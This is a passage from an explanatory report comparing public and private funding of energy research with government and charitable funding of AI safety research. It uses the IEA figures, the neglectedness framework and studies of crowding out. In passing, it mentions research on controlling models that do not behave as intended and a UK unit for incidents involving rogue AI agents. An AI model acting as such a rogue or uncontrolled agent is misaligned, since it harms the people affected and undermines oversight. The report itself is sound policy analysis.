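# Public and private funding of energy research and AI safety research

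## What is being compared, and what does "neglected" mean?

Energy research is the search for better ways to produce, move, store and use energy, from solar cells and reactor designs to power grids and home insulation. Governments pay for much of its early, risky work. AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Much of it happens inside frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A comparison of government budgets therefore covers a different part of each field. How much that matters depends on the purpose of the comparison, which is often to decide whether AI safety is "neglected", a technical term among people who choose where to give money or spend a career.

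### The two fields and their funders

Energy research has an agreed boundary. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of its 32 member countries, counts research, development and demonstration (RD&D) on technologies that extract, convert, transport, store, control or use energy. Basic research counts if it clearly aims at energy technology. Demonstration means running a prototype at or near full scale in a realistic setting. Deployment, the use of a product already on the market, does not count, so a subsidy for rooftop solar panels is excluded. Routine testing, policy studies and the administration of grants do not count either. The IEA takes its definition of research from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Under that definition, the activity must be novel, creative, uncertain, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

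AI safety has no such rulebook and no official spending statistics like those for energy. The core of the field includes research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and robustness (keeping a model reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile). People disagree about the field's boundaries. Some count only work on catastrophic risks from very advanced systems, while others would add privacy, fairness or disinformation.

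Applied to AI, the energy rules would count the invention of a new method for detecting lies in a model's output, but not the routine use of that method before each product launch. They would also exclude most policy analysis and most training of newcomers, which charities often fund as AI safety. Two totals can therefore differ a good deal even when the underlying spending is the same.

Four kinds of funder matter in both fields. Governments pay through ministries, research councils and public laboratories. Companies pay from revenue or capital they have raised. Charities make grants; in AI safety the best-known grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Venture investors buy stakes in young companies, which may then spend the money on research. The IEA's *A critical driver of energy progress* tracks government, corporate and venture funding in energy, but its government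 figures include state-owned companies. Adding a venture investment to the research spending it funds counts the same money twice.

### Who pays and who does the work

The funder of research is whoever pays for it, whether the money stays in-house or goes to someone else. The performer is the organisation that conducts the research, whatever the source of its money. *New Report Reviews Changing R&D Landscape* (2025), from FABBS, a US federation of behavioural and brain science societies, quotes this standard distinction.

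Suppose a battery maker wins a government grant to develop a safer electrolyte. The government is the funder and the company is the performer, so the grant counts as public research funding even though every chemist on the project works for a private firm. Such arrangements are common. According to the NCSES, the US government's statistical centre for science and engineering, 36% of federal research and development funds in fiscal year 2024 went to the business sector and 23% to higher education.

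In AI safety, Open Philanthropy made a five-year grant in 2021 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that works on alignment. Because a charity funds this work and a university performs it, it would appear in a survey of university research but not in a search of government budgets.

National statisticians keep the two views separate. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the handbook behind most official research figures, has them measure research where it takes place, in business, government, higher education and private non-profit bodies, and record separately where the funds came from. Either view gives a usable total, but adding everything governments fund to everything companies perform counts the battery grant twice.

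Company safety work is safety research and related work that a frontier AI company pays for and does in-house. Because the funder and performer are the same, there is no grant for an outsider to look up.

### Three ratios that multiply

In everyday speech, a neglected field is one that gets less than it deserves. The technical sense comes from a framework that Coefficient Giving devised for choosing causes. Its *Cause Selection* lists three criteria: importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little attention it gets from others) and tractability (whether a funder could clearly contribute to progress). These are reasonable as loose criteria, but they provide no way to weigh a problem's size against how crowded it is.

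The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, working with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, turned the criteria into arithmetic. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* starts from the quantity a donor wants to know, the good done by one more dollar, and splits it into three ratios:

- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
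- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying these factors cancels the middle quantities and leaves the good done per extra dollar. 80,000 Hours calls the first two "scale" and "solvability". Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016), then at Oxford, conceded in a talk that the split is mathematically trivial, but defended it on the grounds that the pieces are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. Few people could say what another $1,000 would achieve in a research field, but more would guess at what doubling the field would achieve, which is how 80,000 Hours asks about tractability.

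If R is the amount already committed to a problem, one extra dollar raises it by the fraction 1/R, so the neglectedness ratio is proportional to 1/R and depends on nothing else. For example, an extra $1 million is a 2% increase in a hypothetical field with $50 million and a 1% increase in one with $100 million. If the two fields are equally important and equally tractable, the money does half as much good in the second.

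80,000 Hours scores a problem's neglectedness by how much is spent on it each year. A problem that attracts $100,000 or less gets 12 points, one that attracts $100 billion gets none, and each tenfold rise in between lowers the score by two points. On this scale, missing half of a field's money inflates its score by about 0.6 points, and missing nine-tenths inflates it by two. 80,000 Hours regards a gap of three points or fewer between two problems' total scores as a close call, and claims reasonable confidence only when the gap is four or more. A miscount therefore has to be large to settle a ranking alone, but a smaller one can make a close call look clear.

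Cotton-Barratt prefers the term "uncrowdedness" because some people use "neglected" to mean that a field should get more resources. Almost nobody works on perpetual motion machines, but that doesn't mean anyone should. Climate change gets a great deal of attention, which lowers the value of the next dollar, but it may still rank very high in how much the world should spend on it in total. Likewise, a large R for energy research would not be evidence that the world spends enough on it.

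### When doubling R halves the value of a dollar

The three-ratio formula is true by construction. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that it holds for any curve relating total resources to total impact, so it predicts nothing about further work. The claim that doubling R halves the value of the next dollar also requires the assumption that importance and tractability stay the same as R grows.

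Write s for the share of the problem solved and k for tractability. If k is constant, a small increase in resources adds to s at the rate

ds/dR = k/R, and therefore s = k ln R + a constant.

Progress then follows the logarithm of resources, so each doubling of resources solves the same additional share of the problem, whether funding grows from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion.

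The fullest argument that research has logarithmic returns comes from Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, and from a companion essay on the theory. In this argument, a field is a large collection of separate problems whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude, with no strong link between how hard a problem is and how much its solution is worth. Researchers take the easy ones first. If there are about as many problems that cost $10 million as problems that cost $1 million, the harder batch yields roughly the same benefit for ten times the money, so total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of spending. Cotton-Barratt also assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest, since progress in such a field would come in a jump.

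Some people think of alignment as that kind of field, a single problem that someone either solves or does not. When nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the effort such a problem needs, each doubling of effort has about the same chance of solving it. The expected benefit therefore still rises with log R, even though the actual benefit arrives all at once.

The empirical support is suggestive and no more. Cotton-Barratt cites the number of new drugs approved in the United States, which grew roughly in a straight line while the resources behind them grew exponentially. A logarithmic law predicts that pattern, though he grants that other causes may be at work. He compares the "law" to Moore's law, a decent first approximation. In his own simulations the fit varied with the set-up. With 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and researchers working on all of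 them in parallel, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of effort cut the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4, where the law predicts 2. With 200 such problems the factor was 1.9. (He doubts that the gap matters much in practice, because real fields tend to open up new questions as they grow.)

The 1/R rule is least reliable at the beginning and end of a field, and the beginning is what matters for AI safety. Cotton-Barratt reports a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the number of all contributors. The relation was logarithmic in mature fields and followed a square root in nascent ones. Doubling R lowers the value of the next dollar by about 29% under a square-root curve, compared with 50% under a logarithmic one. Counting first-rate contributors is a rough way to measure progress, so the exact figure deserves little weight,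 but it is plausible that returns diminish more slowly in young fields. If money was left out of R in such a field, including it would probably lower the estimated value of the next dollar by less than the 1/R rule implies.

R is also ambiguous. Cotton-Barratt's argument concerns all the resources a field has ever absorbed, whereas the 80,000 Hours table uses annual spending. The choice makes no difference when comparing two fields that grow at the same steady rate, but it can matter a lot when one field is old and the other is new. A field whose spending has always grown by 3% a year has spent about 34 times its latest annual budget in total, while one that has always grown by 50% a year has spent three times its latest budget. If their budgets were equal today, the slower-growing field's total spending would be more than ten times as large. Usually only annual figures are available, and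 they make fast-growing fields look more crowded than they are.

### Two questions about R

Two questions about what to include in R are whether government budgets understate the effort on AI safety and whether company safety work should count when people judge neglectedness.

Whether a field looks neglected depends partly on which funders are counted, and even a single organisation can count different ones. Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection* prefers causes that get little attention from others, "particularly other major philanthropists", while its *Our Funding Criteria*, written for biomedical research grants, compares combined public and private funding with the burden of disease. 80,000 Hours usually counts only "direct effort", by groups consciously focused on the problem, and leaves out "indirect effort", by groups that are self-interested or work on something adjacent. For example,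 it thinks most progress on ageing has probably come from general biomedical research. A frontier AI company's safety team fits neither label well, because it focuses on the problem but works for a firm with a commercial interest in the result.

80,000 Hours argues that leaving out indirect effort does no harm if the tractability estimate makes up for it. Suppose direct effort is $100 million and other groups spend $300 million that is just as useful. An extra $1 million of direct effort raises the direct total by 1% but the real total by only 0.25%. Counting only direct effort in R therefore makes an extra dollar look four times as valuable as it is, unless the person scoring the problem also recognizes that doubling direct effort would achieve less than it seems, because others have already tried many of the promising approaches. A lower tractability estimate would in principle cancel the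 error, but people often quote spending on its own, as in "the whole field gets only so much a year", with no tractability estimate to correct it.

The other question is whether every dollar in R counts equally. 80,000 Hours allows for a weighted measure, in which each source counts in proportion to how much it helps:

R = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + …

Here each S is what one funder spends and each w is a weight. A weight of one counts the money in full and a weight of zero leaves the funder out, so simply including or excluding funders rules out any weight in between. A dollar that a company spends on safety might deserve a weight below one if the results stay private, or above one if the work needs a model that only the company can study. The definition of the problem must stay fixed while the weights are chosen, since 80,000 Hours warns that measuring importance for one version of a problem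 and neglectedness for another distorts the result. The same weighting rules must also apply to both fields. If a frontier AI company's own spending counts toward R for AI safety, then what battery makers and oil companies spend on their own laboratories counts toward R for energy.

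## Who pays for energy research, and at what stage?

Companies pay for most energy research. The IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026) puts corporate spending on energy research worldwide at over $160 billion a year, almost three times what governments spend. Venture investors add a smaller amount.

| Source of money | Amount | Year | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | $55 billion | 2025 (estimate) | 23% |
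| Companies | over $160 billion | 2024 | 66% |
| Venture investors | $27 billion | 2025 | 11% |

The years differ because company accounts for 2025 were not yet out. This hardly affects the shares, since public spending fell by only about 2% between 2024 and 2025.

Governments therefore supply 23% of roughly $242 billion. Their share is 26% without venture capital, which should arguably be excluded because start-ups also spend it on factories. The IEA uses only early-stage deals when it estimates what start-ups spend on research. Either way, governments fund about a quarter of energy research, and a count of their budgets alone leaves out the rest.

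### Where the corporate figure comes from

The IEA estimates corporate energy R&D from the financial statements of more than 3,000 companies in energy-related industries, most of them publicly listed, but these statements don't itemise R&D by technology. If a company works in several industries, the agency divides its R&D in proportion to its revenue from each, and in some cases adjusts the split after interviews or a closer look at the annual report. A conglomerate that earned 10% of its revenue from wind turbines would initially have 10% of its R&D counted as wind research, even if a third of its engineers worked on turbines. The method probably undercounts research on products that have hardly begun to sell.

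Carmakers' spending is the largest source of uncertainty in these estimates. They account for an estimated $85 billion, more than half of the corporate total and more than all governments together spend on energy research. Their R&D budgets also cover safety, comfort and software, so the IEA assumes, based on interviews and patent filings, that two-fifths goes to energy. Volkswagen spent an average of $23 billion a year on R&D of all kinds from 2022 to 2024, so under this assumption its energy research would cost about $9 billion a year. If the true fraction for the industry were one-fifth, the public share of all energy research would rise from 23% to 28%, and if it were three-fifths, the share would fall to 19%.

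The IEA's data on corporate energy research leave out most unlisted companies, which the agency says make up a non-trivial part of the total. The IEA also struggles to separate energy research from the other work of companies that make aircraft, steel, chemicals or building equipment. Industries of this kind, together with carmakers, spent $350 billion on R&D in 2024, most of it on product development. On the other hand, the R&D that companies report can include routine product development that is not novel or uncertain enough to meet the official definition of research.

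The IEA may have counted some spending by Chinese state-owned companies twice, as both government and corporate spending. China's public spending on energy research is about as large as Europe's, which was $19 billion in 2024. In the extreme case where all of China's public spending also appeared in the corporate total, removing the overlap would put the public share at 25% if the money is counted as government spending and at 16% if it is counted as corporate spending.

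The public figure is also incomplete, because it consists mostly of grants and leaves out loans, loan guarantees and tax breaks, which add up to billions of dollars a year. If a company reports $100 million of R&D and gets $20 million back as a tax credit, taxpayers have paid for a fifth of research that looks entirely private. In 2023, tax incentives made up an average of 55% of government support for business R&D across all industries in 38 OECD countries, but data for energy are scarce. It seems unlikely that governments pay for half of the $242 billion, because they would have to cover about 40% of everything companies report, on top of their own $55 billion.

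Even the figures for grants are partly estimates. The US government has not sent the IEA official figures for any year after 2015, so the agency estimates them from public sources. The agency also recently raised its figure for the EU budget's funding of energy research in 2023 from $2.9 billion to $9.2 billion. The additions included the EU's full contribution to ITER, an international fusion project, and awards for factories that make early commercial products. Funding these factories is close to funding deployment, which the agency's rules exclude.

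None of these corrections brings the government share close to a majority, but they mean it could easily be a fifth or a third rather than about a quarter.

### What each kind of money pays for

The IEA warns against adding the three sources as equals, because doing so understates what governments and venture investors contribute to the riskiest and potentially most disruptive research. Companies spend most of their R&D money on solving problems with existing products and making small improvements to equipment already on the market. For someone who cares about new technologies, a government dollar may therefore deserve more weight than a carmaker's, but the IEA doesn't propose any weights.

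As a technology matures, it becomes more likely to work, but each further step costs more. Wages account for most of the cost of laboratory research, while equipment takes a growing share as a project moves towards a commercial plant. Different funders can tolerate different combinations of risk and cost.

Basic research depends mainly on governments. A company that pays for it cannot keep all of the resulting knowledge from its competitors, and any revenue may be decades away. A further difficulty in energy is that much of the benefit of a cleaner technology goes to the public rather than to the customer who buys it. Without public money, companies would still do some research because of competition, but the IEA cites a large economic literature on why they would do too little.

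Pilot projects use both public and private money. Public grants for energy innovation usually require companies to contribute some of their own funds, and venture investors back start-ups that need to test a prototype. These early venture deals are often smaller than $10 million, which is not enough to bring an energy technology to market.

The next stage, known as the "valley of death", is when a technology needs a large demonstration or a first commercial plant. The technology is still too risky for the banks and infrastructure funds that normally finance power stations, and the plant is too expensive for most venture funds or ordinary research grants. Some of the largest government energy programmes exist to fill this gap, and governments also use loans, guarantees and promises to buy the output. Venture investors sometimes fund projects of this size. In 2025 Commonwealth Fusion Systems,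 a US start-up, raised $860 million towards a demonstration fusion plant. But venture funding for later-stage energy start-ups has fallen by 40% since 2022, compared with 20% for early-stage ones.

Once a product sells, its makers can pay for improvements out of revenue. Many companies spend a very stable fraction of their revenue on R&D, and companies in the same industry tend to choose similar fractions. The corporate total is so large because it grows with sales, and established energy and car companies sell a great deal. The largest companies also put some money into earlier-stage work on radical technologies and first-of-a-kind plants.

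### Lithium-ion batteries and geothermal energy

Much of the early research on lithium-ion batteries took place in government-funded laboratories. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, the United States, Japan and Europe all wanted to import less oil. John Goodenough, a university researcher, had US and UK public grants, and a British government research institute paid for his first lithium-ion patent. Bruno Scrosati built the first prototype at a publicly funded Italian university, using a principle that Michel Armand had proposed at a French public institute. Stanley Whittingham did some of the pioneering work with private money at Exxon, the US oil company.

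Japanese companies turned the idea of a lithium-ion battery into a product. Akira Yoshino of Asahi Kasei patented a prototype in 1986, and in 1991 Sony and Asahi Kasei began selling the batteries for portable electronics. Electric vehicles still accounted for less than 2% of demand for lithium-ion batteries in 2010, so for two decades makers of portable devices provided a market while the batteries improved. Vehicles now account for over 70% of demand.

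Governments helped create that second market. Many countries offered grants for buying electric cars, and in 2011 Nissan received a €220 million public loan to make batteries and electric cars in Europe. China's central and regional governments spent about $1.6 billion on subsidies in 2014. The price of battery cells fell by 75% between 2010 and 2020 as production grew. Little of this later support would show up in the public research total, which excludes loans and subsidies for buying finished cars, since the latter count as deployment.

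Next-generation geothermal energy relied on public money for much longer. Conventional geothermal power comes mostly from places where hot steam lies close to the surface. The newer methods could work almost anywhere. They either crack hot rock so that water can flow through it or circulate fluid through a sealed underground loop to pick up heat. According to the IEA, governments funded nearly all of the early work from the 1970s to the 2010s, including field tests in the United States, France, Germany and Japan. Private companies stayed away because a single failed well can ruin a geothermal project. An oil company can pay for its dry holes with one rich discovery, but a geothermal well earns a thin margin even when it succeeds.

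Two things changed this. From the mid-2000s, engineers could borrow horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing from the shale industry, which had benefited from decades of public research. From 2015, the US Department of Energy planned large trials, including FORGE, a field laboratory that publishes all its results and data. Companies and investors could see how the techniques performed in real rock before they risked their own money.

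Developers first raised money for a commercial-scale project in 2023, about half a century after the first tests. Since 2022, commercial investors have provided more than $4 billion for projects with a combined capacity of nearly 1 gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Public money still helps fund first plants. Eavor, a Canadian company, received a grant of about $100 million from the EU's Innovation Fund for the first plant to use its sealed-loop design. The first commercial plants of the new generation are still under construction, so it is too early to say whether the technology is profitable.

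Both histories support the claim that governments matter most at the start. They are weaker evidence about what would have happened without public money, since the IEA chose them to illustrate the public contribution and both technologies had some success. The agency admits that finding the right comparison is difficult. For instance, evaluators of one US wind research programme relied on expert judgement to assume that costs would have fallen six years later than they did without the programme, and much of the estimated benefit depends on that assumption.

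### Does public money draw in private money or displace it?

A government grant might pay for research that a company would have funded anyway. The company can then spend its own money elsewhere, so total research spending rises by less than the grant, an effect called crowding out. A grant can also have the opposite effect if it gets a project to the point where private investors are willing to join.

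The clearest evidence on energy comes from the US Small Business Innovation Research programme, which requires federal agencies to set aside part of their research budgets for small companies. At the Department of Energy, a company first applies for a Phase 1 grant, worth up to $150,000 in 2013, to show within about nine months that an idea works. Winners can then apply for a Phase 2 grant of up to $1 million over two years. The programme is a good test because it doesn't require matching private money, so any private investment that follows was not a condition of the grant.

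In *Financing Innovation* (2017), the economist Sabrina Howell used the department's selection process as a natural experiment. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win. The average competition has 11 applicants and fewer than two awards. Companies just below the cutoff closely resemble companies just above it, so a later difference between them is probably due to the grant. Howell applied this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to more than 4,500 applicants between 1995 and 2013.

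Winning a Phase 1 grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%, according to an earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014). The effect was stronger for companies that had more trouble raising money. Howell's follow-up for the Department of Energy, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), also found that winners later had 19% more employees and 15% more revenue than they would have had otherwise. Their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, rose by about 250%. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, concludes that the early grants did not crowd out private capital on average.

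That conclusion is convincing for the companies concerned but less certain for energy research as a whole, because an investor who backs a grant winner might otherwise have backed a different energy start-up. Comparing winners with losers cannot distinguish new investment from investment diverted from other companies.

The larger Phase 2 grants did much less. Each competition had few applicants, so Howell could only compare average outcomes for winners and losers. This method tends to overstate a grant's effect, because winners are probably better companies to begin with. Even so, Howell found no significant effect on jobs, payroll, revenue or wages. Patents increased, but by far less per dollar than after Phase 1. This may be partly because stronger companies stayed away, as almost 40% of Phase 1 winners did not seek a Phase 2 grant and Howell found signs that the weaker ones did. Still,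 the results give no reason to think that a grant seven times as large draws in seven times as much private money.

An older study of the same federal programme, which did not focus on energy, found less favourable results. Wallsten (2000) compared 367 grant winners with 90 rejected applicants from 1990 to 1992 and found that the grants displaced private R&D and had no measurable effect on employment, according to Howell's slides for the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body. Howell's sample is much larger, and the cutoff makes for a fairer comparison. But both findings can be true, since Wallsten measured R&D spending and Howell measured whether a company raised venture capital. A company could cut its own research budget after winning a grant and still find it easier to attract investors.

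Later evidence from Europe supports Howell's finding on outside investment. *The causal effects of R&D grants* studies the EU's SME Instrument, a scheme for small companies modelled on the American programme, and also compares applicants on either side of a cutoff. Grants raised companies' investment and their chance of getting private equity funding afterwards. The study covers all industries, so it shows that the American result wasn't peculiar to one department, but it doesn't isolate energy.

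Estimates for larger programmes vary widely. According to evaluations collected by the IEA, each euro of the EU's 2007–2013 research programme brought in €0.85 of private money. For the 2014–2020 programme, the figure was €0.15 for applied research and zero for basic research. Both programmes cover every field, not just energy, and the steep fall may partly reflect changes in method. The zero for basic research is consistent with companies seeing little profit in that work, regardless of who else funds it.

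Companies that receive R&D tax credits typically raise their research spending by about as much as the government gives up in tax. An increase equal to the tax saving means that companies add no money of their own, although the IEA presents it as attracting private capital. No study covers a tax credit for energy research alone.

The best-known study of crowding out in energy, *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?* (Popp and Newell, 2009), tests whether more energy research means less research on other things. It is the working-paper version of a 2012 article in *Energy Economics* and uses US data on 16 industries from 1983 to 1997, with data on seven of them going back to 1973. If extra energy research were entirely new spending, each extra dollar of it should raise total R&D in energy-heavy industries by a dollar. In the main comparison, the estimated effect was statistically indistinguishable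 from zero, which suggests that companies in those industries had moved money from other projects. In industries that do little energy research, R&D did not fall.

Popp and Newell also looked at the patents of individual companies and found that alternative energy companies patented less in other areas when they patented more in energy, but carmakers did not. The two economists point out that a company that stops designing larger engines in order to design hybrids may be doing what a government wants.

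Popp and Newell's industry data also allow a direct but rough test of whether public money displaces private research spending. In energy-heavy industries, more federal funding for research inside companies was associated with a small but statistically significant drop in company-funded R&D. However, the measure covers federal funding for all kinds of research, including defence. The method also uses outside factors such as energy prices to separate cause from coincidence, and in the main analysis these factors were too weakly related to part of what they had to predict. Adding another variable reduced this problem in most versions of the analysis without changing the main results. Popp and Newell also cite a 2007 study by Nemet and Kammen, which used economy-wide data and found little evidence that federal energy research displaces other research.

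The two kinds of displacement affect total energy research differently. If a grant replaces money that a company would have spent on the same battery, total spending on energy research grows by less than the grant. If a company moves engineers from another product to batteries, energy research does grow, but less work gets done on the other product.

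## How much do governments and charities spend on AI safety research?

Outside the companies, charities are the largest source of money for AI safety. They gave about $550 million in 2025, while the main public programmes cost roughly $125 million a year. Both figures include a good deal of non-research work, and some money is counted in both.

### The main public programmes

The UK has the largest government AI safety institute. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the government's science department, receives £66 million per financial year and has more than 100 technical staff. They test leading models before release, brief policymakers and study problems such as how to control a model that doesn't behave as intended. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which it lists separately from its funding.

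The £66 million is a single sum for all of this work, so the share spent on research depends on how much of the testing counts as research. The IEA's rules for energy research would exclude routine tests and briefings for ministers. A reasonable but rough guess is that half of the budget goes to research.

HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI's testing, research and technical standards in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say how many years the money covers. If it covers three, AISI's annual budget will rise to £106 million.

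Much of the rest of that package pays for using AI against biological threats and cyberattacks, which is easy to mistake for safety research. techUK's *Budget Bytes*, a summary from the technology industry's trade association, puts the "AI security" total at more than £415 million, including £165 million for countering biological threats and £130 million for cyber defence. Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists a further £40 million for a unit that will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, which is closer to policing than to research.

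The US counterpart is far smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. For fiscal year 2026, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's budget at $11.0 million and the administration's request for 2027 at $28.0 million. The requested money would pay for testing and research on cyber, chemical and biological threats. It would also fund analysis of Chinese models and promotion of the use of American AI abroad, and at least the promotion is not safety research.

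In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that House Republicans hope to pass an AI bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027. That bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, about nine times its current budget. Even if Congress authorises funding, it would still have to appropriate the money.

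CAISI has problems besides money. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in October 2026 that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. By November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its regular safety assessments, according to the news aggregator Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*.

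Canada's government announced its AI Safety Institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is harder to classify because it enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. Most of this work is regulation, which would not count as research under the rules used for energy research.

### Research agencies and defence

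The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk projects, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Unlike AISI's £66 million, this is the cost of the whole programme, and would be about £15 million a year if spread over four years. Nearly all of it is research. Nine teams work on mathematical methods for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

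The programme has changed direction since then. ARIA had planned to fund one new organisation to do the programme's machine-learning research, with a budget of £18 million according to DevelopmentAid's competition listing, *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). It stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explained that frontier models were improving so quickly that many of the capabilities it wanted would probably arrive anyway. This resembles crowding out, except that the public funder withdrew because it expected companies to make progress.

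ARIA kept the programme's total funding at £59 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, which describes a call offering cybersecurity teams between £2 million and £3.5 million each. As of May 2026, the programme has a sharper focus on tools for mathematical assurance and on cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. It is debatable whether the new work is AI safety research, because software that AI agents have proved secure would help against human hackers as well as against attacks by other AI systems.

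The largest unknown is how much research councils spend on AI safety. UKRI, the body that oversees the UK's councils, has committed £1.6 billion to AI between 2026 and 2030, or £400 million a year. Some of the themes it funds, such as explainable AI and systems that keep a human in the loop, overlap with safety, but others, such as edge computing (running programs close to where the data is produced), have little to do with it. If 5% of the money counted as safety research, that would add £20 million a year, more than twice CAISI's budget.

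Defence money raises a similar problem. The UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research began with £8.22 million from the government, Brian Sims reported in a security trade magazine. It aims to improve cyber resilience, and its partners include the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Protecting an AI system from attackers can prevent serious harm, but much of this research would be worth doing even if AI systems themselves never became dangerous.

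### A range for public spending

The table converts the programmes with usable figures at about $1.33 to the pound.

| Programme | Stated sum | Period | Approximate cost per year | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | One year | $88 million | Testing, research, grants, policy advice |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Whole programme, assumed to last four years | $20 million | Research |
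| US CAISI | $11 million | One year | $11 million | Testing, standards, some research |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years | $7 million | Research and testing |

These add up to about $125 million a year. If only half of what the three national institutes spend goes to research, the total falls to about $70 million.

A broader count that included the new money for AISI (spread over three years), the other $45 million or so of NIST's AI work, and 5% of UKRI's AI budget would come to about $250 million. A sensible range for public spending is therefore $70 million to $250 million a year, depending mainly on how much testing and general AI research is included. Worldwide spending could be higher, since this range leaves out EU research grants and any spending by governments in Asia.

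### What charities give

The figures for charities come from grant databases, announcements and some guesswork. The 2026 column shows mid-year estimates of what each funder would give.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
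| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10 million | $10 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3 million | $3 million |
| **Total** | **about $550 million** | **about $1.8 billion** |

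(For the Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, the table uses one rough annual figure for both years.)

Coefficient Giving supplied more than 70% of the 2025 total. Its main backers are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In 2022, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it spent about $73 million on AI safety, so its funding for the field grew more than fivefold in three years.

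The threefold rise expected in 2026 is much less certain. More than nine-tenths of it comes from projections for Coefficient Giving, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. For these to hold, Coefficient Giving would have to spend as much on AI safety in 2026 as it reportedly gave to all causes in 2025. Longview's second half of the year would have to match its first, when the total on its website rose from $89 million to $266 million.

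The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain of the three estimates. The foundation had announced $130 million in grants by the middle of 2026 and planned to give away $1 billion during the year. The $1 billion covers life sciences, economic impact, community support and what the foundation calls AI resilience, which would get $250 million if the money were split evenly. That amount would cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, as well as the safety of AI models.

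### Why the charitable total overstates research

Most of these charities want to reduce the risks from AI by whatever means they think will work, not just research. Coefficient Giving also has a team for US AI policy. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants liability laws and speed limits for AI development. BlueDot Impact began as a training organisation. The energy figures leave out most non-research spending of this kind.

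Some of the money has little to do with AI safety, even in a broad sense. The $400 million for Coefficient Giving combines its fund for advanced AI with a general fund for global catastrophic risks, which can include pandemics. Macroscopic Ventures and Longview both support work on the welfare of AI systems, which concerns harm to AI rather than harm from it. But Coefficient Giving does not publish every grant, so it could be spending more on AI safety than the listed grants suggest.

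Grants for general support are harder to classify because the recipient decides how much to spend on experiments and how much on campaigns or office rent. In 2022, for example, Open Philanthropy gave $5.16 million to the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, without tying it to a project. A donor's database therefore doesn't show how much research such a grant paid for.

The timing of grants also distorts the annual figures. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI a five-year grant of about $11 million. A database records the full amount in the first year, although the centre would spend about $2.2 million a year. In a fast-growing field, totals based on new grants exceed what researchers have spent.

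Double counting is a smaller problem. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, which now also makes grants, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund sends some of its money through Manifund. In 2022 about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy. Lightcone Commons draws on Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, so it overlaps with three other rows of the table. But these five small funds make up only about 3% of the total in 2025 and a similar share in 2026. Only Longview could cause a large overlap, because it mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give, and another funder might also report the money it counts.

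None of these funders reports what share of its spending goes to research. If the share was between one-third and two-thirds in 2025, charities paid for $185 million to $370 million of research. The lower figure is more than the $125 million cost of the four public programmes, including their testing and administration, but less than the broadest total for public spending.

### Funds that mix public and private money

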